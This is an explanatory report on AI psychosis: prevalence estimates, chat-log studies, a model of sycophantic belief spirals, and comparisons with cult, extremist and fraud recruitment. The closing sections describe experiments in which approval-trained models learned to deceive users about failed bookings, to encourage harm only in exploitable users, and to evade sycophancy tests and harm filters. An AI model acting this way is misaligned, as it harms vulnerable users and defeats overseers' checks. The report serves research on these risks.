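To check the method, Alexander also asked how many of these people were identical twins or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, against known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is good evidence that 150 is roughly the right number of people, but weaker evidence that respondents can count cases of psychosis. They may undercount, because most people know a friend's name but may not know about his delusions. They may also overcount, because a respondent may stretch "100 closest friends" to include an acquaintance with a dramatic story, but is unlikely to do so for someone just because he is called Michael.

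Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions. Six didn't seem psychotic at all. The other 60 break down as follows:

| Condition before and after chatbot use | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factors, adopted odd beliefs but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors, became fully psychotic | 6 |

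His strict estimate, which counts only the last group, is 1 in 100,000 people a year. Among 800 million users, that would mean 8,000 cases a year, compared with 80,000 at the loose rate.

The strict rate is about 4% of the rate of new psychosis cases expected from Jongsma and colleagues' work, similar to the 5% rise in the illustration above. But the 6 cases behind it may not be excess cases. Among 623,400 people, about 166 would develop psychosis in a year without any chatbots. If 6 of those 166 happened to be talking to ChatGPT a lot as they fell ill, and their friends blamed ChatGPT, the survey would have produced the same strict rate even if ChatGPT had caused none of the cases. On the other hand, the strict rate leaves out people with an existing illness or risk factors who became much worse because of a chatbot, and the hospital records suggest that they are the majority.

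### What the chat logs add

Chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote more reliably than clinical notes or friends' accounts can. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, one of whom had died by suicide. Some logs came from responses to a survey, and others came through a support group called the Human Line Project. Because the logs held 391,562 messages, the researchers had an AI model label them using 28 categories they had developed by reading the logs. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

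By this count, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of chatbot messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Most chatbot messages were sycophantic, although the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as they did otherwise.

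The researchers checked the messages about suicide and violence by hand. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbots encouraged these thoughts in 33% of cases according to the paper's summary of its findings, but in 17% according to its main text, so the number of encouraging replies could be about 27 or about 14. Either number is alarming, but neither can support a precise estimate.

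The logs strongly suggest that chatbots played an active part in at least some of the delusions. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. But the study cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions, because it had no comparison group and included only people who said that a chatbot had harmed them and whose logs showed signs of delusion. The same flattery may appear in the logs of thousands of people who were unaffected by it, and Moore and colleagues warn that their categories also fit ordinary conversations. The study also lacked diagnoses and medical outcomes. Most of the logs whose model could be identified came from GPT-4o, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that current chatbots still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals.

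### Who is susceptible

The hospital records and Alexander's survey both suggest that most people with AI psychosis had some earlier vulnerability. That supports the concentration claim, but it doesn't mean anyone could have identified these people beforehand.

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports on a survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 that included a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis. High scorers were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot. But among people who had tried one, 22% of high scorers used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. High scorers were also more likely to see a chatbot as a friend or therapist. Depending on the question, between 13% and 31% of them reported an interaction related to delusions, such as using a chatbot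 in a way that reinforced a paranoid belief.

In the sample, 28% scored above the cutoff. At the rate from Jongsma and colleagues, about one adult in 3,800 develops a psychotic disorder each year, so very few high scorers will develop one in any given year. A developer that treated everyone above the cutoff as susceptible would be including a large minority in which serious harm was still rare.

The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether chatbots worsen early symptoms or early symptoms lead people to chatbots. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that the vulnerability comes first, causes heavy use and then gets worse because of it. In that case, heavy use would be both a cause and a symptom, so simply comparing heavy and light users would exaggerate the harm.

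A 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different combinations of text or voice and types of conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so this trial also cannot show whether heavy use was the cause. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare chatbot use with none. It was much too small to study psychosis, since the base rate implies about 0.02 new cases among 981 people in four weeks.

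Individual case reports suggest that temporary conditions also matter. The UCSF psychiatrists treated a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She had hardly slept for days, was taking prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another case, in which clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

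These people might have been much less susceptible a month earlier. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. Isolation could make someone more susceptible because they no longer have friends around to object to a strange idea. Alexander compares this to folie à deux, a rare condition in which an isolated person adopts the delusion of the one person they talk to, and usually recovers once the two are apart.

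This evidence best supports the idea that a fairly large group has some lasting vulnerability, and that a much smaller, constantly changing part of that group is in danger at any one time. The evidence isn't strong, because clinicians are more likely to write up striking cases and because sleep loss is both a cause and an early symptom of mania.

### How a chatbot could mislead a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) argues that delusional spiraling doesn't require any special vulnerability. It presents a mathematical model of a user who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In the paper's example, she wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out giving each answer a 50% chance of being true.

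Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.
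4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot was impartial.

For such a user, a report that points towards danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each report of danger therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, one report of danger takes her to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. As she grows more confident, she voices the opinion more often, and a sycophantic chatbot gives her more support for it. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure, the point at which Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic.

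The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of several levels of sycophancy. Half of the simulated users ended in a catastrophic spiral when the chatbot was always sycophantic, compared with hardly any when it was always impartial (below 1%, by the model's arithmetic). Sycophancy in just a tenth of the replies raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but less often. In the model, therefore, some of the damage comes from the feedback between user and chatbot, and not just from the false information.

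Chandra and colleagues then made the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she had to judge how far to trust it. Spirals became much rarer but still occurred. Moderate sycophancy was more dangerous to her than extreme sycophancy, which she could detect quickly. A chatbot limited to true statements could still mislead her by choosing which ones to mention.

All the users in the model start out identical, but when the chatbot is always sycophantic, half become certain of the falsehood and the other half of the truth. Which belief a user ends up with depends mostly on luck in the first few rounds. If real conversations work like this, the people who spiral may have been no more susceptible than the people who didn't, which is a problem for the concentration claim.

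But the result depends heavily on the starting belief. Few people are 50% sure that they are trapped in a false universe, which is what one man described by Chandra and colleagues came to believe. They note that spirals are rarer when the starting belief is more accurate. The table, calculated from the model's rules, shows how much rarer they are when the chatbot is always sycophantic.

| Initial confidence in the false belief | Chance of a catastrophic spiral |
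|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 31% | 10% |
| 23% | 3% |
| 16% | 0.5% |
| 8% | 0.005% |

A user who starts at 50% is about 10,000 times as likely to spiral as one who starts at 8%. The chatbot flatters both of them, but the second user usually voices the correct opinion, so the flattery mostly reinforces it. A ratio of 10,000 is enough for a susceptible 0.1% of users to account for most of the harm. The model is therefore compatible with the claim that harm is concentrated in a susceptible few, provided that "susceptible" means already half-convinced rather than irrational. The exact ratio is unreliable because it depends on the strength of the evidence and on the assumption that the chatbot flatters in every reply.

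Other assumptions also limit how well the model applies to real people. The simulated user considers a single yes-or-no question, never gets bored and hears about it only from the chatbot. The model also leaves out physical effects such as lost sleep. A stubborn person who ignored the chatbot altogether would resist it better than the model's ideal reasoner, which Chandra and colleagues regard as an upper limit on how well humans could resist. The model shows that sycophancy could be sufficient to create a false belief, but it provides no information about how many of the world's delusions began that way.

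### Measuring the causal share

Better estimates would require data on the same people over time, including people who use chatbots heavily and stay well. UCSF and Stanford are planning to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. If the delusions usually appear in the records before the heavy use begins, chatbots are probably aggravating illness more often than starting it. If the heavy use comes first, the chatbot still may not have started the illness, because psychosis often develops gradually and talking to a chatbot all night may be its first symptom.

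Psychiatrists could also learn from what happens when patients stop using a chatbot. If the chatbot is sustaining a delusion, as the comparison with folie à deux suggests, taking it away should help more than it does in patients whose chatbot use was incidental. Psychiatrists would have to separate this effect from those of medication and sleep, since patients in hospital usually get both at the same time as they lose the chatbot.

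The most convincing evidence would come from a randomised experiment. A developer could give some users its ordinary assistant and others a less sycophantic version, then compare their rates of psychosis using health records, with the users' consent. Nobody would receive a chatbot designed to be harmful. But the experiment would need about 26 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise from a base rate of 25 per 100,000.

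A study could use the developer's own signal rates as the outcome without needing medical records, but the chatbot version might affect what people disclose as well as how ill they are. A warm, flattering assistant could seem to cause distress only because people confide in it more.

An experiment among people at high risk could be far smaller. If 1% of them would normally develop psychosis within a year and the more sycophantic assistant doubled that rate, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough. If it raised that rate by only 5%, as in the illustration for the whole population, each group would need about 640,000. A trial with a few thousand high-risk participants could therefore detect the harm only if it was strongly concentrated among them, which makes it a fairly direct test of the claim that the harm falls mainly on a susceptible few.

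## Comparing AI influence with recruitment by cults, extremists and fraudsters

Until someone runs such a trial, researchers can also study influence that works on very few people by looking at human recruiters. Cults, extremist groups and fraudsters approach many people and fail with nearly all of them. A recruitment funnel divides this process into stages, from first contact to committed membership. Multiplying together the share of people at each stage who move on to the next gives the overall conversion rate.

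The comparison is mainly relevant to the claim that a deliberate manipulator would do best by targeting a susceptible few. Each conversation takes a human recruiter time, and sometimes money, which limits how many people they can pursue. A chatbot can hold a similar conversation while taking very little of its operator's time or money.

### How many recruits a cult keeps

In the 1970s the Unification Church (the Moonies) recruited through residential workshops where members gave guests constant attention and flattery. The sociologist Eileen Barker (1984), in *The making of a moonie*, followed about 1,000 people who attended one in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls that she needed about two years to start the research on her own terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of the church's British members.

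The table shows what happened to the guests, in round numbers. The one-year figure comes from Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, and the others come from a 1984 review of the book in *The Spectator*.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a two-day workshop | 1,000 | |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 10% |
| Full-time members one year later | 50 | 50% |
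| Full-time members two years later | 40 | 80% |

Many people dropped out before this point. According to Wikipedia, fewer than one in 200 people who visited a church centre were still in the movement two years later. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter similarly found that of 104 guests at American workshops, about 70% left within two days and 9% eventually joined.

A 4% conversion rate is far higher than any estimate of AI psychosis, but it applies only to guests who had already agreed to give up a weekend. If one adult in 1,000 would accept such an invitation (an invented figure), the church could convert about one adult in 25,000. That falls between Scott Alexander's loose and strict estimates for AI psychosis, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. The match depends entirely on the invented figure, but the example shows how much a conversion rate depends on the group it is measured in, which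 for chatbots is usually everyone with an account.

A low conversion rate also doesn't prove that the converts were unusually susceptible. If every guest had the same 4% chance of becoming a lasting member, 1,000 guests would still produce about 40 members, and which 40 would be a matter of chance. The rising shares in the table are some evidence that the guests did differ, since retention improves when the least interested people leave first. But retention would also improve if everyone started out alike and grew more attached the longer they stayed.

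Inviting the other 960 guests back the next month could have helped the church distinguish between these explanations. About 38 more would have become lasting members if everyone had the same 4% chance each time, but hardly any would have if only a fixed minority was susceptible. An invitation a year later would be harder to interpret, because some of the 960 might have lost a job or a parent and become susceptible for the first time.

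### From extreme opinions to action

Extremist groups need people to act, and opinions don't reliably predict who will. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) therefore classifies opinions and actions separately. Its opinion pyramid runs from people who don't care about a cause, through those who believe in it and those who justify violence for it, to those who feel a personal duty to commit violence. Its action pyramid runs from doing nothing, through legal activism and illegal acts, to attacks on civilians. People can skip levels in both. Moskalenko and McCauley (2023) note that some terrorists had never been activists.

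The two psychologists cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, but they estimate that perhaps hundreds had taken jihadist action. They conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

The exact percentage is uncertain, partly because careless answers can badly distort small percentages in a poll. If 2 of the 5 percentage points came from people who had misread the question, only 30,000 adults would hold the opinion. Assuming 500 of them act, the share who act would be 1.7% instead of 1%, so the vast majority would still not act.

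Many people also act without holding radical opinions. McCauley and Moskalenko describe people who join a violent group to follow someone they love, gain status, take personal revenge or escape their problems. A chatbot could therefore change thousands of people's opinions without leading any of them to act. It could also lead a devoted user to act without changing that user's political opinions, and studies that measure only opinions, such as the eight-week persuasion trial described earlier, would miss this.

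This research also suggests that susceptibility can be temporary. McCauley and Moskalenko use the term "unfreezing" for a loss of social connection that opens a person to new people and ideas, for example after a death or a move away from home. Unfreezing strengthens the effect of other motives, such as grievance or the desire for status.

The people most susceptible to an extremist group may not be those most susceptible to a chatbot. Researchers had concluded by the early 1980s that mental illness was no more common among terrorists than among other people from similar backgrounds. By contrast, most of the patients whose psychosis worsened after chatbot use had already received psychiatric treatment. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one type of lone attacker with weak social ties and mental health problems, especially depression. Such attackers more closely resemble isolated chatbot users,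 but they are rare even among terrorists.

### The labour behind online recruitment

Islamic State's online recruitment shows how much work it can take to influence a few people. In *Tailored Online Interventions* (2015), J. M. Berger estimated that at least 40,000 Twitter accounts actively supported the group, with perhaps 2,000 posting mainly in English. Dozens of supporters, at least, were trying to recruit Americans. US authorities had arrested at least 60 people that year for crimes in support of the group, though Berger stresses that most people who posted in support would never act.

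Recruiters worked in small teams, and a conversation that went beyond first contact typically involved at least one person formally aligned with the group, and often four or five. Recruiters often posted 50 or 60 times a day, and some more than 250, so a potential recruit could find someone to talk to at almost any hour.

If four recruiters each spent two hours a day on one person for three months, they would spend 720 hours in total. At that rate, 50 recruiters working eight hours a day could handle only 50 potential recruits at once, and most of those potential recruits might never do anything.

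Social media had already made first contact easy. In *How terrorists recruit online and how to stop it*, Berger attributes part of the group's success to the number of people it could sift through. The group also used bots to spread its propaganda until platforms began suspending accounts on a large scale. But bots in 2015 could not hold a long, personal conversation, so the later stages of recruitment still needed human recruiters.

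Chatbots can hold such conversations, and some users talk to them for longer than any team of recruiters could spend on one person. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each with their chatbots. If the chatbots wrote half of these and a person would have needed two minutes for each, a person doing the chatbot's part would have spent more than 340 hours on each user. Nobody was trying to recruit these users. An extremist group would have to find a model that would do the work and keep the developer from noticing, but labour would no longer be the main limit.

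### When rare targets become worth pursuing

The effect of making conversation less laborious is easiest to calculate for fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the fraudster's choice of whom to pursue as a classification problem, much like the one OpenAI faces when it looks for users in distress. The fraudster's false positives are people who take up time and never pay.

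In Herley's model, a share *d* of the population is viable, which means that pursuing them succeeds and brings a net gain of *G*. Pursuing anyone else wastes a cost of *C*. The fraudster can't be sure who is viable and ends up pursuing a share *tp* of the viable people and a share *fp* of the unviable ones. The fraud makes a profit if the gains exceed the waste:

d × tp × G > (1 − d) × fp × C

If the fraudster can't tell the two groups apart at all, tp equals fp and both cancel out. Rearranging what is left gives the break-even share of viable people:

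d > C / (G + C)

Suppose a victim is worth $2,000 and a wasted pursuit costs $20, one of Herley's example costs. The fraud breaks even if 20 / 2,020 of the people pursued, or about one in 100, are viable victims. If a chatbot takes over the conversation and cuts the cost to $0.20, the break-even share falls to about one in 10,000. The $2,000 and the $0.20 are assumptions.

Most fraudsters can do somewhat better than chance, so they don't have to pursue everyone. The same inequality shows how selective they need to be:

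tp / fp > ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

If 0.1% of people are viable targets, a fraudster who pays $20 per pursuit must be about ten times as likely to pursue a viable person as an unviable one to profit. At $0.20 per pursuit, the required ratio falls to 0.1, so even choosing people at random is profitable.

A fraudster who wants to maximize profit, not just break even, will score people by how promising they look and target them from the highest score down, stopping when the next person would cost more than they are likely to bring in. Herley assumes that viable people tend to score higher than unviable people, but that the two groups' scores overlap. The table applies Herley's model to a fraudster who, given one viable and one unviable person, would score the viable one higher 90% of the time.

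| Viable share of population | Viable people pursued at $20 | Viable people pursued at $0.20 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | more than 99.9% | 1.2 times |
| 0.1% | 36% | 99% | 2.8 times |
| 0.01% | 5% | 82% | 16 times |

When conversation is expensive, susceptible people are safer if they are rare. If they make up 0.01% of the population and a conversation costs $20, a fraudster leaves 95% of them alone, because finding them would mean wasting too much time on everyone else. At $0.20 a conversation, most of that protection disappears. This is a good argument for the targeting claim, since cheap conversation increases the danger most where susceptible people are rarest.

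But cheaper conversations also make the fraudster less selective. In a population of a million people, of whom 0.1% are viable, the most profitable strategy is to pursue about 15,000 people when a conversation costs $20, and about 643,000 when it costs $0.20. Only 985 of those 643,000 are viable, so most of the population receives manipulative messages even though few people lose money. An investigator posing as an ordinary user would therefore have a fair chance of encountering the fraud, and hundreds of thousands of people who didn't fall for it could report it.

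Chatbots could also put ordinary people at risk by doing the work that now limits scammers. Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" explains that sending emails takes little work, but answering the replies takes a lot. A preposterous story about Nigerian millions puts off nearly everyone who would later become suspicious, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible. A more plausible email would attract more victims but make less money, because the scammer would also spend time on many people who eventually backed out. If a chatbot answered the replies, the plausible email could become profitable, and people who would have laughed at the Nigerian story might lose money too.

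Cheaper attempts also reduce the risk of running out of money before finding a victim. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a fraudster with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt can make 500 and has about a 60% chance of finding no victim. At $0.20 each, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts, and it is practically impossible for all of them to fail.

The extra attempts also provide data. Herley points out that fraudsters need many examples of victims to learn how to recognise them, but can't find many victims until they have learned. Cheaper conversations make this problem easier to overcome, and a company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users hardly faces it.

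Besides the cost of conversation, a fraudster has to pay for accounts that banks and platforms haven't blocked and a way to move the money. If each wasted pursuit cost another $5 in blocked accounts and phone numbers, the break-even share would be about 0.26%, compared with 0.01% when conversation is the only cost. Developers and banks can therefore protect susceptible people without identifying them, by making each wasted attempt more expensive. Herley's model also treats viability as fixed, but people may grow more wary as AI fraud becomes common.

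### Users who spread AI personas

The model assumes that somebody wants something from the victim. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes a kind of recruitment in which it is unclear whether anybody does. Lopez was investigating AI psychosis but found a broader pattern on Reddit. A chatbot, usually GPT-4o, would take on a character that claimed to have awakened. The user would start posting on the character's behalf, often in text the chatbot had written, and lose interest in earlier hobbies. Many users then shared prompts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, or set up forums and websites devoted to them. Lopez calls the characters "spiral personas", after a symbol that recurs in their writing.

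Lopez found 115 cases by reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts without help from AI. The search covered about half of a list of relevant Reddit communities, plus some not on the list. Lopez estimates the total at 2,000 to 10,000 people, or between 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users at the time.

The upper estimate is 87 times the number of recorded cases, so it is largely a judgement. Lopez had seen many more cases than the 115 and knew of similar communities on other platforms. The method still misses anyone who kept the experience private. One commenter argued that more than a million people could be affected if those affected post as rarely as most internet users do, but thought a few thousand more likely if the personas turn nearly everyone they affect into an active promoter.

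The total is also not a count of people harmed. Lopez considers psychosis the exception and many of the cases benign, but believes that most personas are harmful, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs. Another commenter objected that these users might simply have believed they were helping a sentient being in trouble, which would explain their behaviour even if they were mistaken. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a large part but thought the chatbots had also inflated users' sense of their own importance. Others replied that the users were probably self-important already. Nobody can settle this disagreement without a record of what the users were like beforehand.

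According to Lopez, the strongest predictors were psychedelic or heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Lopez drew these impressions from public posts, with no comparison group, and people who post about their awakened chatbot may also be more open about drug use. The cases also included successful software developers and people who had previously sneered at AI enthusiasts.

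The timing is stronger evidence. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a sharp rise at the start of April, and a decline in August after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which it soon brought back. The number of people interested in mysticism can't have changed much in those months, but the model or its features probably did, and Lopez suspects an update in late March. Users copying each other could have steepened the rise, but copying alone wouldn't explain why the cases centred on one model. If a change to the model can start and slow a wave of cases, a developer may be able to prevent many of them without knowing who is susceptible.

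It is less clear whether the personas spread from user to user. Lopez tried a few of the shared prompts on GPT-5, and about half produced a similar character. The prompts may carry the persona, or they may only trigger something the model would readily do anyway. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, tries to work out what the comparison with parasites would predict, while acknowledging important differences. Lopez counted only the people at the end of the recruitment funnel, not those who saw such a prompt and ignored it, so the cases don't give a conversion rate.

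### Where the comparison breaks down

Human groups can offer things that a chatbot can't, such as the companions and shared way of life that a full-time member of the Unification Church gained. Personal ties also matter in extremism. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study of 172 participants in anti-Western jihad in which links between friends and relatives were key to understanding how people came to take part. Other research found that most foreign fighters who went to Iraq travelled in small groups. A chatbot can tell a user that he has been chosen for a great mission, but it can't provide comrades who treat him as a hero or would be ashamed of him if he backed out. This suggests that a chatbot alone is less likely than a group to move someone from belief to action that requires personal sacrifice.

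On the other hand, groups make demands that put people off. Becoming a full-time Moonie meant changing one's whole life, which must have deterred many guests who had enjoyed the workshop. A chatbot user can drift into a false belief without facing such a decision. Joining a group is also easier for outsiders to notice. Parents may notice that their daughter has moved in with a religious movement, but not that she talks to a chatbot until four in the morning.

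People often seek out the group or chatbot that is said to have influenced them, which weakens the evidence for its influence. Some people contacted Islamic State's recruiters first, and Berger notes that mainstream news coverage often prompted their interest. Barker's 4% includes people who might have joined some other demanding movement if they had never met a Moonie. If a quarter of the 40 lasting members would have done so (an invented share), the workshops would account for only 30. Chatbot users start the conversation themselves and often already hold the belief, so the evidence about them needs the same correction. Nobody knows how large the correction should be in either case.

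The biggest difference is that recruiters have aims. An extremist recruiter wants a particular kind of action, gives up on people who seem unlikely to take it, and steers the rest towards the same cause. A sycophantic model mostly follows the user's lead. One user may end up believing in a new theory of physics and another in a plot by the neighbours, and they are unlikely to act together. This influence doesn't build a movement, but it can badly hurt users and the people around them.

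Lopez's cases are a partial exception, since people with very different interests ended up promoting the same themes. Lopez thinks this pattern most likely emerged without malice, but doesn't rule out that the personas act deliberately. Copies of one model share the same tendencies, so they can push thousands of users in a similar direction even if nobody chose it, whereas human recruiters would have to organise to do the same.

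The comparison with human recruitment therefore fits best when a person or group uses a chatbot as cheap labour to persuade people towards some aim, and perhaps offers them a community to join. It fits an ordinary sycophantic assistant much less well, unless training gives the model a goal of its own. This happened when models rewarded for simulated users' approval learned to single out the users they could manipulate.

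## Finding out whether a model singles out vulnerable users

A chatbot could harm vulnerable users more than others for three reasons. It may behave the same way with everyone, while only some people respond badly (uniform behaviour). Training may have taught it to behave worse with some users than with others (learned targeting). Or the operator, the business that deploys the model, may have given it an instruction that it carries out by exploiting what users tell it about themselves (instructed targeting).

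A tester can look for both kinds of targeting by comparing the replies that different users get. That comparison can't reveal harm from a model that treats everyone the same, because the difference lies in the users. Advice to skip breakfast is harmless for most users but could be dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that several models were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users, across several topics and ways of disclosing the vulnerability. Assessments that lump all users together miss this gap, but the gap alone doesn't show that a model is singling anyone out.

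### Training on simulated approval

The main evidence that training can teach targeting comes from the experiments by Williams and Carroll. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. They then trained it further in repeated rounds, each with four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening of each conversation in advance, often with notes on the user's life and character.
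2. Another AI model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs down.
4. They train the model to write more replies like those with a thumbs up and fewer like those with a thumbs down. The next round starts with the updated model.

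The training includes no instruction to manipulate anybody, but when all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to write them within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool kept failing and users couldn't see the error. They disliked hearing about failures, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

One test of whether the model would single people out used a therapy setting, in which users described a temptation such as gambling, drinking, theft or violence. Some users rewarded replies that encouraged them to give in, and the notes about them hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice, and the notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable in this way, the model learned to encourage harm with them and behave properly with the other 98%.

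In one extreme example from the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more cards. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to hide it.

### Why 2% of users can be enough

The fraudster's break-even formula also applies to the model. If encouraging a harmful plan raises the expected rating by *G* when the user rewards such replies and lowers it by *L* when the user doesn't, encouragement raises the rating on average when *p* is above L / (G + L). Here *p* is the probability that this user rewards such replies, given the conversation so far.

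If nothing distinguishes the users, p is 2%, and encouragement produces a net gain only if G is more than 49 times L. If the notes raise p to 90%, G only needs to be more than a ninth of L. Being rare therefore protects exploitable users only as long as nothing they write distinguishes them from other users.

In follow-up experiments where half of the users were exploitable, Williams and Carroll tested several kinds of clue. In one experiment, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the model more careful.

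In another experiment, all conversations opened the same way, so the model could find out who was exploitable only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with everyone else. If these rates held when only 2% of users were exploitable, 1,000 conversations would include 15 harmful ones with exploitable users and 196 with others. Targeting this inaccurate would mostly harm users who aren't exploitable, and they might complain. However, the researchers expect the rates to depend on the mix of users, and the formula suggests that a model would become more cautious as exploitable users became rarer.

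In these experiments, "exploitable" means only that a user rewards harmful replies. Real users who do so may not be lonely or ill, and a model may recognize them by a clue that no tester would think to check.

### Why standard checks missed it

Williams and Carroll ran two standard sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on their trained models. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained only on exploitable users. The therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model.

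This makes sense given what the tests contain. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong answer, and nothing in the question marks the user as exploitable. Even a test on a representative sample of the therapy users would have shown harmful replies rising by at most 2 percentage points.

The researchers also tried two safeguards. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the test scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

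The second safeguard was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the training step. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles
- a five-point scale of harm with a strict cutoff
- using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter detected harmful replies well, but the model could still learn to write them from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter had trouble detecting this, even though it had been told that users couldn't see the errors and that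 hiding them was deceptive.

Reading a model's reasoning may not expose targeting either. When the researchers had a trained model write private notes before replying, the notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Some showed a willingness to deceive the user, supposedly for the user's benefit, but openly malicious reasons were rare.

### How far the result extends

These experiments show that approval training can produce targeting, but not how often it does in practice. An AI model played the users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. Williams and Carroll concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real people give this kind of feedback, which seems very likely. It is less clear whether such people give enough feedback to affect training, and whether the clues in real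 conversations are as informative as the notes were.

The models were also small. The researchers repeated the experiments on Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and found a similar rise in harmful behaviour, but they don't seem to have repeated the case where 2% of users were exploitable. Independent replications on newer models are hard to find. A larger model would probably be better at noticing clues about the user, but it would also start with more thorough safety training, so it's hard to guess which way its result would differ.

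### Whether real users reward harmful replies

Developers train models on real users' reactions. OpenAI did so in the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did so with the heart reactions that people leave in the Meta AI chatbot. Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety.

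In a live trial with randomly assigned users, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but it scored worse on helpfulness and safety in offline tests. The heart predictor sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. When hearts had too much weight, models began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

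Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so a minority who react often could strongly influence training. If, hypothetically, 2% of users were 20 times as likely as everyone else to leave a heart, they would supply 29% of all hearts. The predictor also saw up to ten turns of the conversation, so it could in principle learn that the same reply pleases some people more than others. But Han and colleagues describe a trained model with a more positive and bubbly tone, which sounds more like uniform behaviour than targeting.

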